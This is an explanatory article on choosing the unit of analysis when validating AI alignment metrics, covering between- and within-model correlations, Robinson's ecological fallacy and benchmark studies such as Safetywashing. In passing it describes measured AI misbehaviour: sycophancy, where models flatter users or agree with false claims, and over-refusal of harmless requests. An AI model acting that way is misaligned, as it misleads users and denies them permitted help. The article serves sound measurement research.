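# Models, Prompts and Items: Choosing the Unit of Analysis When Validating Alignment Metrics

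## Three levels at which two scores can agree

An alignment metric scores an AI model, usually a large language model, on some property of its behaviour, such as its honesty or its bias against a group of people. One metric might measure sycophancy by counting how often a model gives way to a user who is plainly wrong. Another might count how often a model changes its advice when the person in the question is a woman instead of a man. Developers use these scores to compare models and to judge whether a change in training has worked, so it matters whether a score measures the property it is named after.

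Checking this is called validation. A common method is to compute the correlation between the test's scores and those of a second test of the same property. The correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and a high one counts as evidence for both tests. Researchers must first choose the unit of analysis, which is what a single data point stands for: a whole model, one question to one model, or one answer from a pool of many models' answers. The same answers can give a correlation of +1 under one choice and −1 under another.

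### Constructs, metrics, items and prompts

A construct is the property that a score's designers want it to capture, such as sycophancy or gender bias. A metric is a set of test items and the rule that turns the answers into a score. An item is one test question or task with its scoring rule. For example, an item might present a sum with a wrong answer supplied by the user, and score one point if the model endorses that answer. A prompt is the full text the model receives, consisting of the item, the wording template around it and any system message (a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's words). One item can appear in many prompts, and a model may answer it differently in each.

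The standard vocabulary for validation comes from psychology. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes convergent validity, evidence that two metrics of the same construct agree, from discriminant validity, evidence that metrics of different constructs agree less than metrics of the same one. Discriminant validity matters because a metric can fail validation by agreeing too closely with metrics of something else.

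Every test combines a trait with a method. Some of the variation in scores comes from the trait, and some comes from the format, the rater or the apparatus. Two tests that share a format can therefore agree even if they measure different traits, which is called a method effect. To separate trait from method, a researcher needs at least two of each. Suppose an evaluator measures sycophancy and gender bias, each once with multiple-choice questions and once with free text that a second model grades. That makes four scores and six correlations. The correlation between the two sycophancy scores should be clearly above zero. It should also exceed the correlation between multiple-choice sycophancy and free-text bias, which share neither trait nor format, and the correlation between multiple-choice sycophancy and multiple-choice bias, which share only the format.

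Published tests often fell short of this. Campbell and Fiske reexamined Kelley and Krey's 1934 data on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, as rated by classmates and as scored on a word-association test. Correlations between the two methods for the same trait ran from 0.10 to 0.16, while correlations between different traits within the classmates' ratings ran from 0.63 to 0.78. The ratings mostly reflected the classmates' general opinion of each child. Campbell and Fiske also complained that most publications reported only a fragment of the full matrix, often a single correlation between two measures of one trait, and that such fragments hide the problem. Marsh and colleagues, in a paper accepted in October 2025, report that psychologists still cite the approach heavily.

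Campbell and Fiske treated the independence of two methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, meaning that a test gives consistent results, while agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. If two sycophancy tests use the same multiple-choice template and the same grader, agreement between them is mainly evidence of reliability, whatever the tests are called.

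Their matrices correlate scores across individuals, mostly people and in one case laboratory animals. If an evaluator applies the method to AI with each model in place of a person, the correlations describe differences between models, which may not be what the evaluator wanted to know.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Spearman (1904) credited Francis Galton with the idea of expressing the relation between two measurements on a scale from 1, for perfect correspondence, through 0, for independence, to −1, for perfect inverse correspondence. Galton's example was that people with long arms usually have long legs. The usual measure today is the Pearson correlation. For pairs of scores x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ it is

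r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Each term in the numerator is positive when both scores are above their averages or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below. The denominator scales the result to stay between −1 and +1, and r equals −1 or +1 only if all the points lie on a straight line.

The Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to the ranks of the scores, so it depends only on their order. If five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on one metric and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 on the other, the Spearman correlation is +1, but the Pearson correlation is only about 0.7 because 100 is so far from the other scores. An evaluator who only wants to know whether two metrics put models in the same order will usually prefer Spearman.

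### One table, three correlations

Spieß (2009), in slides on this problem for users of the statistics program Stata, starts from a correlation of 0.72 between job satisfaction and commitment to the employer and asks where the association lies. The correlation alone doesn't show whether more satisfied employees are also more committed, or whether some departments have happier and more loyal staff, with no such link among individuals within each department.

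Language model scores have the same layered structure. They can be arranged in a table with one row for each model and one column for each prompt, where each cell holds a pair of scores, x from one metric and y from another. A small invented example has three models and three prompts.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
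| B | (4, 6) | (5, 5) | (6, 4) | (5, 5) |
| C | (7, 9) | (8, 8) | (9, 7) | (8, 8) |

The between-model correlation uses one data point per model, the pair of averages in the last column. These three points lie on a rising straight line, so the correlation is +1. The within-model correlation uses the prompts of a single model as data points. For model A these are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), which lie on a falling straight line, so the correlation is −1, as it is for B and C. The pooled correlation uses all nine pairs, ignoring which model produced them, and is +0.8.

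All three figures are correct. A model that scores high on x also scores high on y, but a prompt that raises a model's x lowers its y. The pooled figure of 0.8 mixes these two facts, and nobody could recover either from it alone.

A between-model correlation needs only two averages per model, and each average can come from entirely different items. A within-model correlation needs paired scores, so the evaluator must obtain both scores on the same prompt or run both metrics under the same series of settings, such as different system messages. When two benchmarks have no prompts in common, published results often allow only a between-model correlation, whether or not it answers the evaluator's question.

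### Robinson's states and the ecological fallacy

The best-known treatment of this problem in social science is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Sociologists at the time often had data for areas but not for individuals, so they correlated percentages across cities, counties or states and drew conclusions about people. Robinson called these correlations ecological and used the 1930 United States census to compare them with correlations among individuals.

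The census counted about 97 million people aged ten and over. In Robinson's table, about 9.9 per cent of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1 per cent of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy among persons was positive, at 0.118. When Robinson correlated the percentage of foreign-born with the percentage of illiterates across states, he got −0.526, and across the Census Bureau's nine large divisions of the country, −0.619. Someone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

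Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and that the state correlation should be −0.46, which still has the opposite sign from the individual-level correlation.

Robinson's explanation was arithmetical. If a state has 100 people, of whom 20 are foreign-born and 10 are illiterate, these totals fix its position in the ecological scatter plot. They do not fix how many of the ten illiterates are foreign-born, which could be any number from none to all ten. Half of the immigrants are illiterate if all ten are foreign-born, and none are if all ten are natives. The correlation among persons depends on how many people in each state are both foreign-born and illiterate, while the ecological correlation depends only on the totals, so the two need not correspond.

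The signs differed in 1930 because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native population was comparatively literate. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) analysed the same census with a model that has a term for persons and a term for states. The mix of race and nativity in each state could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between states, and state laws that segregated schools had a strong effect, strongest for Black Americans. Like states, models differ from one another, in their training data and their developers' choices. These differences can move two scores together across models without linking the two behaviours inside any of them.

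Inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages is an error called the ecological fallacy. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) traces the term to the sociologist Hanan Selvin in 1958 and the idea at least as far back as the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939. Thorndike invented data for twelve city districts, giving each resident an intelligence score and a number of rooms per person. *The ecological fallacy*, which reworks Thorndike's tables, reports that the correlation between the two measures was exactly zero inside every district, 0.45 across all residents and 0.91 across the district averages.

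A person measured many times is a closer parallel to AI evaluation than a state full of people. Kurz uses an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker, in which faster typists make fewer typos because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but any one typist who hurries makes more. He simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each. The correlation between speed and errors was about −0.7 across typists on a single occasion, while the correlations within typists clustered around +0.3. Kurz concludes that "the" correlation between typing speed and typos has no definite meaning. He built the simulation to have this pattern, so the results show that the pattern is possible but are not evidence about real typists.

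### How the three correlations fit together

The three correlations obey an exact relation. Let η_x² be the share of the variance in metric x that lies between models, meaning the part that would remain if every answer were replaced by its model's average, and let η_y² be the same share for metric y. Then

r_total = η_x η_y r_between + √(1 − η_x²) √(1 − η_y²) r_within

Here r_total is the pooled correlation. r_within is the correlation, pooled across models, of the remainders left after subtracting each model's average from its scores. r_between is the correlation of the model averages, with each model weighted by its number of prompts. Robinson wrote the relation with the ecological correlation as a weighted difference between the total and within-area correlations. The R documentation page *Covariance Theorem Decomposition of Bivariate Two-Level Correlation* describes a function that computes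 the six quantities on the right-hand side.

In the invented table, the nine x scores run from 1 to 9 with an average of 5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 60. Replacing each score with its model's average reduces the sum to 3 × (9 + 0 + 9) = 54. Differences between models therefore account for 54/60 = 0.9 of the variance in x, and the share is the same for y. The formula gives 0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is the pooled correlation.

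The weights depend on how far apart the models' averages are, and so on which models the evaluator included. Suppose the three models were closer together, with averages of (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and the pattern within each stayed the same. The between-model correlation would still be +1 and the within-model correlation −1, but half of the variance would now lie between models and the pooled correlation would drop to 0. With averages only half a point apart, it would be −0.6. An evaluator could raise it again by adding one very weak and one very strong model. A pooled correlation from one study may therefore not carry over to a study with a different selection of models.

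When the two shares are equal, the pooled correlation is a weighted average of the other two and must lie between them. In Thorndike's data the within-group term is zero, so the correlation of 0.45 for all residents equals η_x η_y times the correlation of 0.91 across districts. The product η_x η_y is therefore about one half.

Robinson noticed that ecological correlations tend to be larger than individual ones, and that they grow as the areas grow. In his other example, race and illiteracy, he found correlations of 0.203 among persons, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions. He argued from the formula that the ecological correlation will be larger than the individual one whenever the correlation inside the areas is no larger than the correlation in the whole population, which he took to be the usual case. Something similar holds for models, because averaging over hundreds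 of items smooths out what is peculiar to each answer. Suppose 30 per cent of the variance in both metrics lies between models, the model averages correlate at 0.9, and the answers of any one model correlate at only 0.1. The pooled correlation is then 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. Two papers could correctly report 0.9 and 0.1 from the same data.

A low within-model correlation may be due to noise, which in either metric pushes the correlation towards zero even if the two constructs are related. A single answer is a noisy measurement, particularly if the score is only yes or no. An evaluator can reduce the noise by collecting several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores before computing the correlation.

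### What each correlation is good for

People validate alignment metrics for at least three different purposes, and each purpose calls for different evidence.

Ranking models is the simplest case. A company choosing among ten models wants to know whether the one that scores best on a cheap test would also do best on a more expensive one. It is comparing models, so the relevant figure is the between-model correlation. *Seeing the Forest from the Trees* (Lubinski and Humphreys, 1996) made the same argument for psychological tests. It held that when a test is used to predict how groups perform, researchers should correlate group averages, and that correlations across individuals lead readers to misinterpret the data and dismiss a useful predictor. By the same reasoning, a weak within-model correlation doesn't count against a metric used only to rank models.

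The ecological fallacy is therefore an error of inference, and the ecological correlation itself is a legitimate statistic. Subramanian and colleagues also warn against the opposite error, which they call the individualistic fallacy. In their analysis, the individual-level relations between illiteracy and race or nativity weakened considerably once they allowed for differences between states. An evaluator who assumes that a result from a single model describes models in general makes a comparable mistake.

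A developer may also want a cheap metric to flag prompts or outputs of one model for human review. The model is fixed and the prompts vary, so the developer needs the within-model correlation for that model. In the invented table, a reviewer who used metric x to find model A's worst cases on y would pick prompt 3, which has the highest x but the lowest y of the three. The reviewer could not have foreseen this from the between-model correlation of +1. The pooled correlation of 0.8 is easier to mistake for evidence about single answers, because it is computed from them.

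The hardest purpose is predicting the effect of a change to one model. A developer trains a model further on a few thousand examples, or rewrites its system message, and metric x improves. The developer wants to conclude that y, which is slow or expensive to measure, has improved too. A correlation between x and y across models is weak evidence for this, because models differ in size, training data and developer, and any of these differences could affect both scores.

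A within-model correlation removes those differences, but it describes how the scores change across prompts when the model stays the same. The developer wants to know what happens when the model changes. Something in the prompts may drive both scores. For example, the model may flatter users more when they sound upset and also agree more with their false claims. Training it to flatter less could then leave its agreement with false claims unchanged, even if the two scores were closely correlated across prompts.

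A typist who hurries makes more errors, which is the positive relation between speed and errors within persons. A typist who takes a course may become faster and make fewer errors. Both changes raise one person's speed, but they move errors in opposite directions. The effect of the course resembles the relation between persons, but nobody could have predicted that from either correlation, because the effect on errors depends on how the typist becomes faster.

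Epidemiologists have a similar debate about exposure and disease. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a widespread belief that associations among individuals are by nature closer to causes than associations among groups, and attributes it partly to decades of warnings about the ecological fallacy. The belief confuses choosing the right unit with establishing a cause. Choosing the right unit removes one source of error, but a correlation at that unit can still come from a common cause.

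To support a claim about changes, a developer has to alter the model in several ways, measure metrics x and y before and after each alteration, and check whether the shifts in x go with the shifts in y. Each alteration is then one data point. The result supports predictions only for similar alterations, since a developer who trains directly against metric x may lower the score without changing the construct.

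### Uncertainty when answers come in groups

A correlation computed from a sample should come with an estimate of how far it might be off, and the bootstrap is a general way to get one. The analyst draws data points at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the correlation. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results gives an interval for the estimate. The procedure treats the data points as independent, but answers from the same model are not independent.

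The cluster bootstrap draws whole groups instead of single points, so each time it draws a model, it includes all of that model's answers. The invented table allows only 27 possible draws of three models. In 3 of them the same model appears three times, and the pooled correlation is −1. In 12 it is +0.5, and in the remaining 12 it is either 0.8 or about 0.85. The interval therefore runs from −1 to 0.85, which reflects how little three models can establish about a pooled correlation. An ordinary bootstrap over the nine answers would make the 0.8 look much more reliable than it is, because the chance of drawing all nine answers from one model is only 1 in 6,561.

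The same logic applies to model families, which are groups of models that share a base model, a developer's training recipe or a direct line of descent. The analyst can draw families instead of individual models. The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as a given set of related models.

Having few groups also keeps the interval for a between-group correlation wide, however many measurements each group contributes. *End-tidal CO2 responses and ventilatory correlates during voluntary hyperventilation*, a pilot study of 30 people with 2,298 observations, reports correlations at both levels with bootstrap intervals. The level of carbon dioxide at the end of a breath correlated with the time taken to breathe out at 0.617 within persons (interval 0.542 to 0.699) and 0.268 between persons (interval 0.035 to 0.495). The between-person interval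 is about three times as wide. For the body's output of carbon dioxide, the correlations had opposite signs, −0.087 within persons and 0.357 between them, but both intervals include zero, so these results are not enough to conclude that the sign really changes.

The cluster bootstrap fails when there are very few groups. In the invented table, the three model averages lie on one line, so the between-model correlation is +1 in every draw that contains at least two different models and undefined in the others. The interval would run from +1 to +1, and a reader might take that for certainty even though it rests on three data points.

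## Safety benchmarks compared across dozens of models

Researchers usually check whether safety benchmarks agree by running them on many models and correlating the scores, with each model as one data point. The most obvious difference between models that can make two scores rise together is general capability. A large model with a lot of training does better than a small one on almost any test with right answers, including many tests presented as measures of honesty, ethics or fairness.

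*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured the extent to which gains in capability are presented as gains in safety, which is what the title means.

### A capability score from twelve benchmarks

They needed a single number for each model's general capability, and they built it from twelve benchmarks with right answers. These included MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage). The scores form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. After rescaling each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score:

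capability score of model i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12

Here z_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and the squares of the weights w add up to 1.

They did this separately for 27 base models, trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. The first component accounted for 78.3 per cent of the variance among base models and 70.8 per cent among chat models. With twelve unrelated benchmarks, each component would account for about 8 per cent. The chat models' scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. These scores only place models relative to others in the same set.

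A large first component mainly shows that the benchmarks correlate with each other, and it does not prove that models have one underlying ability. Among chat models, the average correlation between pairs of the twelve benchmarks was 0.675, which alone implies a first component that explains about 70 per cent of the variance.

For each safety benchmark, they then computed the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capability scores, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The table shows some of the results.

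| Benchmark | A high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Right answers about long passages | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Right judgements about everyday conduct | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Replies that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Fewer stereotypes | 0.29 | −0.32 |
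| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Less social bias | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful content | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 | −0.91 |

For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests meant to measure much the same thing. They treat correlations below 0.4 as low. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. ETHICS correlated with the capability score about as closely as the two math sections correlate with each other, so it adds little to what the capability benchmarks already show about a model's rank.

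Some correlations with capability were negative, because more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon. A developer who scales up a model should expect its ETHICS score to rise and its sycophancy to get worse, although Ren and colleagues classify both benchmarks as machine ethics.

The correlations for two of the bias benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ's ambiguous questions, changed sign between base and chat models. They are modest in both groups, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. With 26 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7, by the standard approximation, so the 0.4 cut-off can't separate benchmarks sharply. The real uncertainty is larger because eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, and so aren't independent.

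### General capability as a common cause

A correlation of 0.67 between ETHICS and TruthfulQA across the chat models would be weak evidence of convergent validity for a broader construct such as good values, because capability alone could account for it. ETHICS correlates with the capability score at 0.82 and TruthfulQA at 0.81. If capability were the only thing the two benchmarks had in common, their expected correlation would be 0.82 × 0.81, or about 0.66.

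The partial correlation separates this part from the rest. For two metrics x and y and a third variable z, it is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √( (1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²) )

The partial correlation between x and y controlling for z equals the correlation between the errors left after predicting x and y separately from z with straight lines. It can also be computed on ranks. For ETHICS and TruthfulQA, with capability as z, an observed correlation of 0.67 gives a partial correlation of about zero. An observed 0.80 would give 0.40, and an observed 0.50 would give about −0.5, which would mean that among equally capable models, those scoring higher on ETHICS tended to score lower on TruthfulQA.

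Two safety metrics can also correlate only because both depend on capability. Among chat models, sycophancy and WMDP scores correlate with capability at −0.67 and −0.89. If capability were the only link between them, they would correlate with each other at about 0.6, the product of those two figures. A small, weak model would look safe on both benchmarks, and an analyst might take the correlation as evidence of a general safety trait. For the same reason, ETHICS and sycophancy would correlate at about −0.55. Ren and colleagues did not compute partial correlations, so how much these benchmarks agree at equal capability remains an open question for their models.

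Partial correlation removes only the capability that the capability score captures. Suppose two metrics each correlate at 0.9 with true capability and share nothing else, so that they correlate with each other at 0.81. If the capability score also correlates at 0.9 with true capability, it correlates with each metric at 0.81, and the partial correlation between the metrics is 0.45 when it should be zero. A modest positive partial correlation may therefore be leftover capability.

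Subtracting capability can also remove part of the construct. A model can't avoid repeating a misconception about medicine unless it knows the truth, so knowledge is part of what TruthfulQA is supposed to test. Whether to subtract it depends on how the score will be used. A company choosing a model for its staff may want the unadjusted score, while a researcher who claims to have made a model more honest needs to show more improvement than greater knowledge alone would produce.

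How strongly a safety benchmark correlates with capability also depends on which models are tested. The chat models in *Safetywashing* range from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, so differences in capability will dominate the scores on any benchmark that depends on it. Among ten models of nearly equal capability, the same benchmarks might hardly correlate with it.

The right metric depends on the unit of analysis, as measures of calibration show. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, with lower scores better. It is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, called refinement, which shrinks as the model's answers become more accurate. A model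 that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Their Brier scores, counting only whether the chosen answer is right, are 0.09 and 0.24.

When a researcher compares two ways of adjusting one model's confidence, the model's accuracy stays the same, so the Brier score may isolate calibration. Across the chat models, however, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score on MMLU had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while the root mean squared calibration error, which omits the refinement term, had a correlation of only 0.201. They doubt that a norm of holding the model constant would be enough, because later work tends to ignore such norms, so they recommend metrics that exclude capability by design.

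### Forty-eight benchmarks and 53 models

*Safetywashing* compares every safety benchmark with capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks with one another, on a larger scale. They ran 56 benchmarks, 17 testing capability and 39 testing safety, on 53 chat models from 31 model families, including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. To limit the cost, they drew 1,000 items from any benchmark that had more.

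They adapted the matrix of traits and methods that Campbell and Fiske devised for psychological tests. That design requires every trait to be measured by every method, and existing benchmarks don't cover every combination. They also had no validated benchmark to use as a standard. They therefore read the paper that introduced each benchmark and grouped the benchmarks by a shared label, called the assigned concept. There are four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias).

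The labels are judgement calls, and the results depend on them. TruthfulQA counts as a knowledge benchmark here, while *Safetywashing* discusses it under truthfulness. The unsafe behaviour group contains WMDP, a sycophancy test and a set of questions about advanced AI risks, which seem to have little in common.

They first dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5 per cent of the scale, so the ranking carried little information. On the other four, the ranking depended on whether models followed the answer format. They detected this by comparing their results with those of HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford, for the three models the two projects shared. One rejected benchmark, bAbI, asks for single-word answers, but 52 of its items have a two-word answer, such as the two steps of a route. Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52. The main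 analysis used the remaining 48 benchmarks.

For every pair of benchmarks, the study computed the Spearman correlation between their model rankings, then averaged the correlations within and between concepts. Benchmarks with the same capability label agreed consistently, but those with the same safety label agreed much less, by an average of 0.29. Correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were widely scattered, with many near or below zero.

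Benchmarks with the same label should also correlate more strongly than benchmarks with different labels. Among capability benchmarks, excluding summarisation, pairs with different labels correlated as strongly as pairs with the same label, and the difference rounded to 0.00. A general factor that drives scores on both reasoning and knowledge tests would produce this pattern, and the high correlation among reasoning tests would then be weak evidence that they measure reasoning in particular.

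Four safety concepts (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour) correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. The absolute correlations differed by only 0.04 on average, so it is safer to treat them as about equally strong. The unsafe behaviour and privacy scores correlated negatively with capability, as WMDP did in *Safetywashing*. A developer can weaken that correlation by training a model to refuse questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues scored each refusal as a wrong answer. A low WMDP score can therefore mean either that a model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to answer.

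Over-refusal benchmarks, which measure how often models decline harmless requests, worked as their designers intended. Their average correlation with refusal benchmarks was −0.42, with all benchmarks scored so that higher meant more desirable behaviour. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

None of these figures controls for general capability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work could subtract the first principal component of the whole correlation matrix from every benchmark, which amounts to a partial correlation. If the safety benchmarks contribute to that component, subtracting it would also remove some of what they have in common. The capability score in *Safetywashing* avoids this problem because it excludes the safety benchmarks under test.

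### Shared formats and shared judges

Method effects can also make two benchmarks agree. Desai and colleagues looked for them first in the bias benchmarks, several of which score gender and race separately. If the scores measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two different benchmarks should agree more closely than the gender and race scores from a single benchmark. Instead, the correlation between two targets in the same benchmark was on average 0.72 higher than the correlation between two benchmarks with the same target. An evaluator who used one benchmark to show that gender bias and racial bias are correlated across models would mostly be reporting a property of the benchmark.

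They then examined score format in the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. The three formats are multiple choice, free text that must match a reference answer exactly, and free text graded by a second language model. When they clustered the benchmarks by the similarity of their model rankings, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests that use free text graded by a model.

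To measure this, they used a partial Mantel test, a regression in which each data point is a pair of benchmarks. The outcome is the pair's correlation across models, and the predictors are whether the two benchmarks share a concept and whether they share a format. Ordinary p-values would be far too small because each benchmark appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The Mantel test instead shuffles the benchmarks' labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a coefficient as large as the real one.

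When the three formats were treated as separate categories, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept, both statistically significant. When benchmarks were divided only by whether they used a judge model, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. Under this second coding, a shared format helps predict the agreement between two benchmarks, and a shared concept adds nothing.

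The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a judge model, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does, so grouping benchmarks by judge is almost the same as separating refusal from everything else. The regression can separate the effect of the judge from that of the concept only by using the one refusal benchmark without a judge and pairs of judge-free benchmarks that measure different concepts, such as reasoning and comprehension. Since reasoning and comprehension both depend heavily on capability, such pairs should correlate well despite their different labels, which lowers the concept coefficient. A cleaner test would give the same refusal questions to the same models in several formats.

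The default judge was Qwen3-30B, which is also one of the 53 models under test. Rescoring four of the benchmarks with Llama-3.3-70B left the gap between the format and concept coefficients unchanged at 0.58. This rules out the quirks of one judge as the explanation, at least for these four, but not tendencies that judge models share, such as counting a polite but evasive reply as a refusal.

*Safetywashing* compares different ways of scoring models on the same TruthfulQA questions. On the multiple-choice version, chat models' scores correlated with capability at 0.81. When the models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o judged whether they were true, the correlation dropped to 0.33. It rose to 0.73 when the score also counted how informative the answers were, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying very little. The same dataset can thus look like a capability test or like something largely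 separate from capability, depending on the scoring rule. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reversal on a narrow topic. Models that ranked at the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom on passage-completion items about the same religion.

### Does BBQ measure bias?

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) is the best-known bias test in the set. In a typical item, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The text doesn't contain this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the man may be following a stereotype, but it may also just be reading carelessly. Developers often report only the accuracy score, which doesn't distinguish the two. In a list of recent releases that Desai and colleagues compiled, BBQ was the only bias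 benchmark for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

They tested whether BBQ's label as a bias benchmark fits. They took the average absolute correlation between BBQ accuracy and the reasoning benchmarks, then subtracted its average absolute correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference, which they call the relabelling statistic, was 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Across models, BBQ accuracy therefore correlates more strongly with reasoning than with other measures of bias.

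The results in *Safetywashing* suggest a reason. As a contrast to its ambiguous questions, BBQ includes a second set in which the text does contain the answer. Performance on this second set correlated with the capability score at 0.77 among chat models. The accuracy score that Desai and colleagues used averages the two sets, so half of it comes from something close to an ordinary reading test.

The relabelling statistic can be positive either because BBQ resembles a reasoning test or because the other bias benchmarks have so little in common that nothing correlates well with them. Both may be true here, since the bias group showed some of the weakest internal agreement. If general capability raises the correlation with reasoning, the statistic will also favour reasoning for any benchmark that even slightly measures capability. A partial correlation that controls for capability would help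 to decide between these explanations.

DecodingTrust-Fair gave a similar result, 0.14 in favour of knowledge over bias. In this benchmark, a model predicts from a person's attributes, including race and sex, whether they earn more than $50,000, and is scored on the gap between groups. A model with more knowledge of the actual distribution of incomes may show a larger gap and so get a worse score. The correlation with knowledge is therefore negative, but it still counts towards the statistic, which uses absolute values.

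The procedure does not relabel every benchmark. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, kept its label when compared with reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, with statistics between −0.62 and −0.52.

### Item-level scores with one trait value per model

Desai and colleagues also ran what they call an item-level analysis on the 37 benchmarks whose answers are either right or wrong. Despite its name, this analysis does not show how behaviours are related within an AI model, because of the statistical model they used.

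Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who may have answered different questions. In the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, each test-taker m has a trait value θ_m and each item i has a difficulty b_i, and

P(m answers i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − b_i))

If trait and difficulty are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half. It rises to 0.73 if the trait exceeds the difficulty by 1 and falls to 0.27 if the trait is lower by 1. For safety benchmarks, "correct" means whatever response earns credit, such as refusing a harmful request.

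For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two versions of the statistical model to 80 per cent of the answers and used each version to predict the remaining 20 per cent. One version gave each language model a single trait value for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate value for each. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, one value per language model should predict about as well as two.

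The measure of prediction quality was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ΔAUC is the AUC with two trait values minus the AUC with one. A ΔAUC near zero means one shared trait is enough.

The average ΔAUC was 0.012 within capability concepts and 0.032 within safety concepts, consistent with the weaker correlations among safety benchmarks. It was 0.011 between reasoning and knowledge, smaller than the 0.016 within reasoning, and 0.062 between refusal and over-refusal, the largest for any pair of concepts.

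These differences look tiny partly because both versions include item difficulties, which account for much of the predictive accuracy. Only the rest depends on how many trait values a model has. Short benchmarks also bias the comparison towards one shared trait. The analysis cuts the longer benchmark down to the length of the shorter, and a trait value estimated from very few items is unreliable, so estimating a separate trait for each benchmark may not improve predictions even if the traits differ. The mathematics benchmark MATH had only 30 items in the sample.

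The 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal could come from a single tendency to decline requests, which raises the refusal score and lowers the over-refusal score, so it doesn't show that models have two separate traits. The shared-trait version assumes that a higher trait value raises the chance of success on both benchmarks, so it cannot fit two scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe behaviour scores for this reason, but report no reversal for over-refusal.

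The two analyses give conflicting results for a handful of pairs. CALM, a bias benchmark, correlated at 0.57 with EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, but the pair had a ΔAUC of 0.063. Spearman correlations depend only on how the models are ordered. The shared-trait version also requires the models to be about equally far apart on both benchmarks, so two benchmarks can rank models similarly and still fit it badly.

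The item-level analysis is still a comparison between models. The fit of θ and b uses only two sets of totals, the number of items each model got right and the number of models that got each item right. Which items a model got right does not affect its trait value as long as the totals stay the same, a limitation that Robinson's state totals shared.

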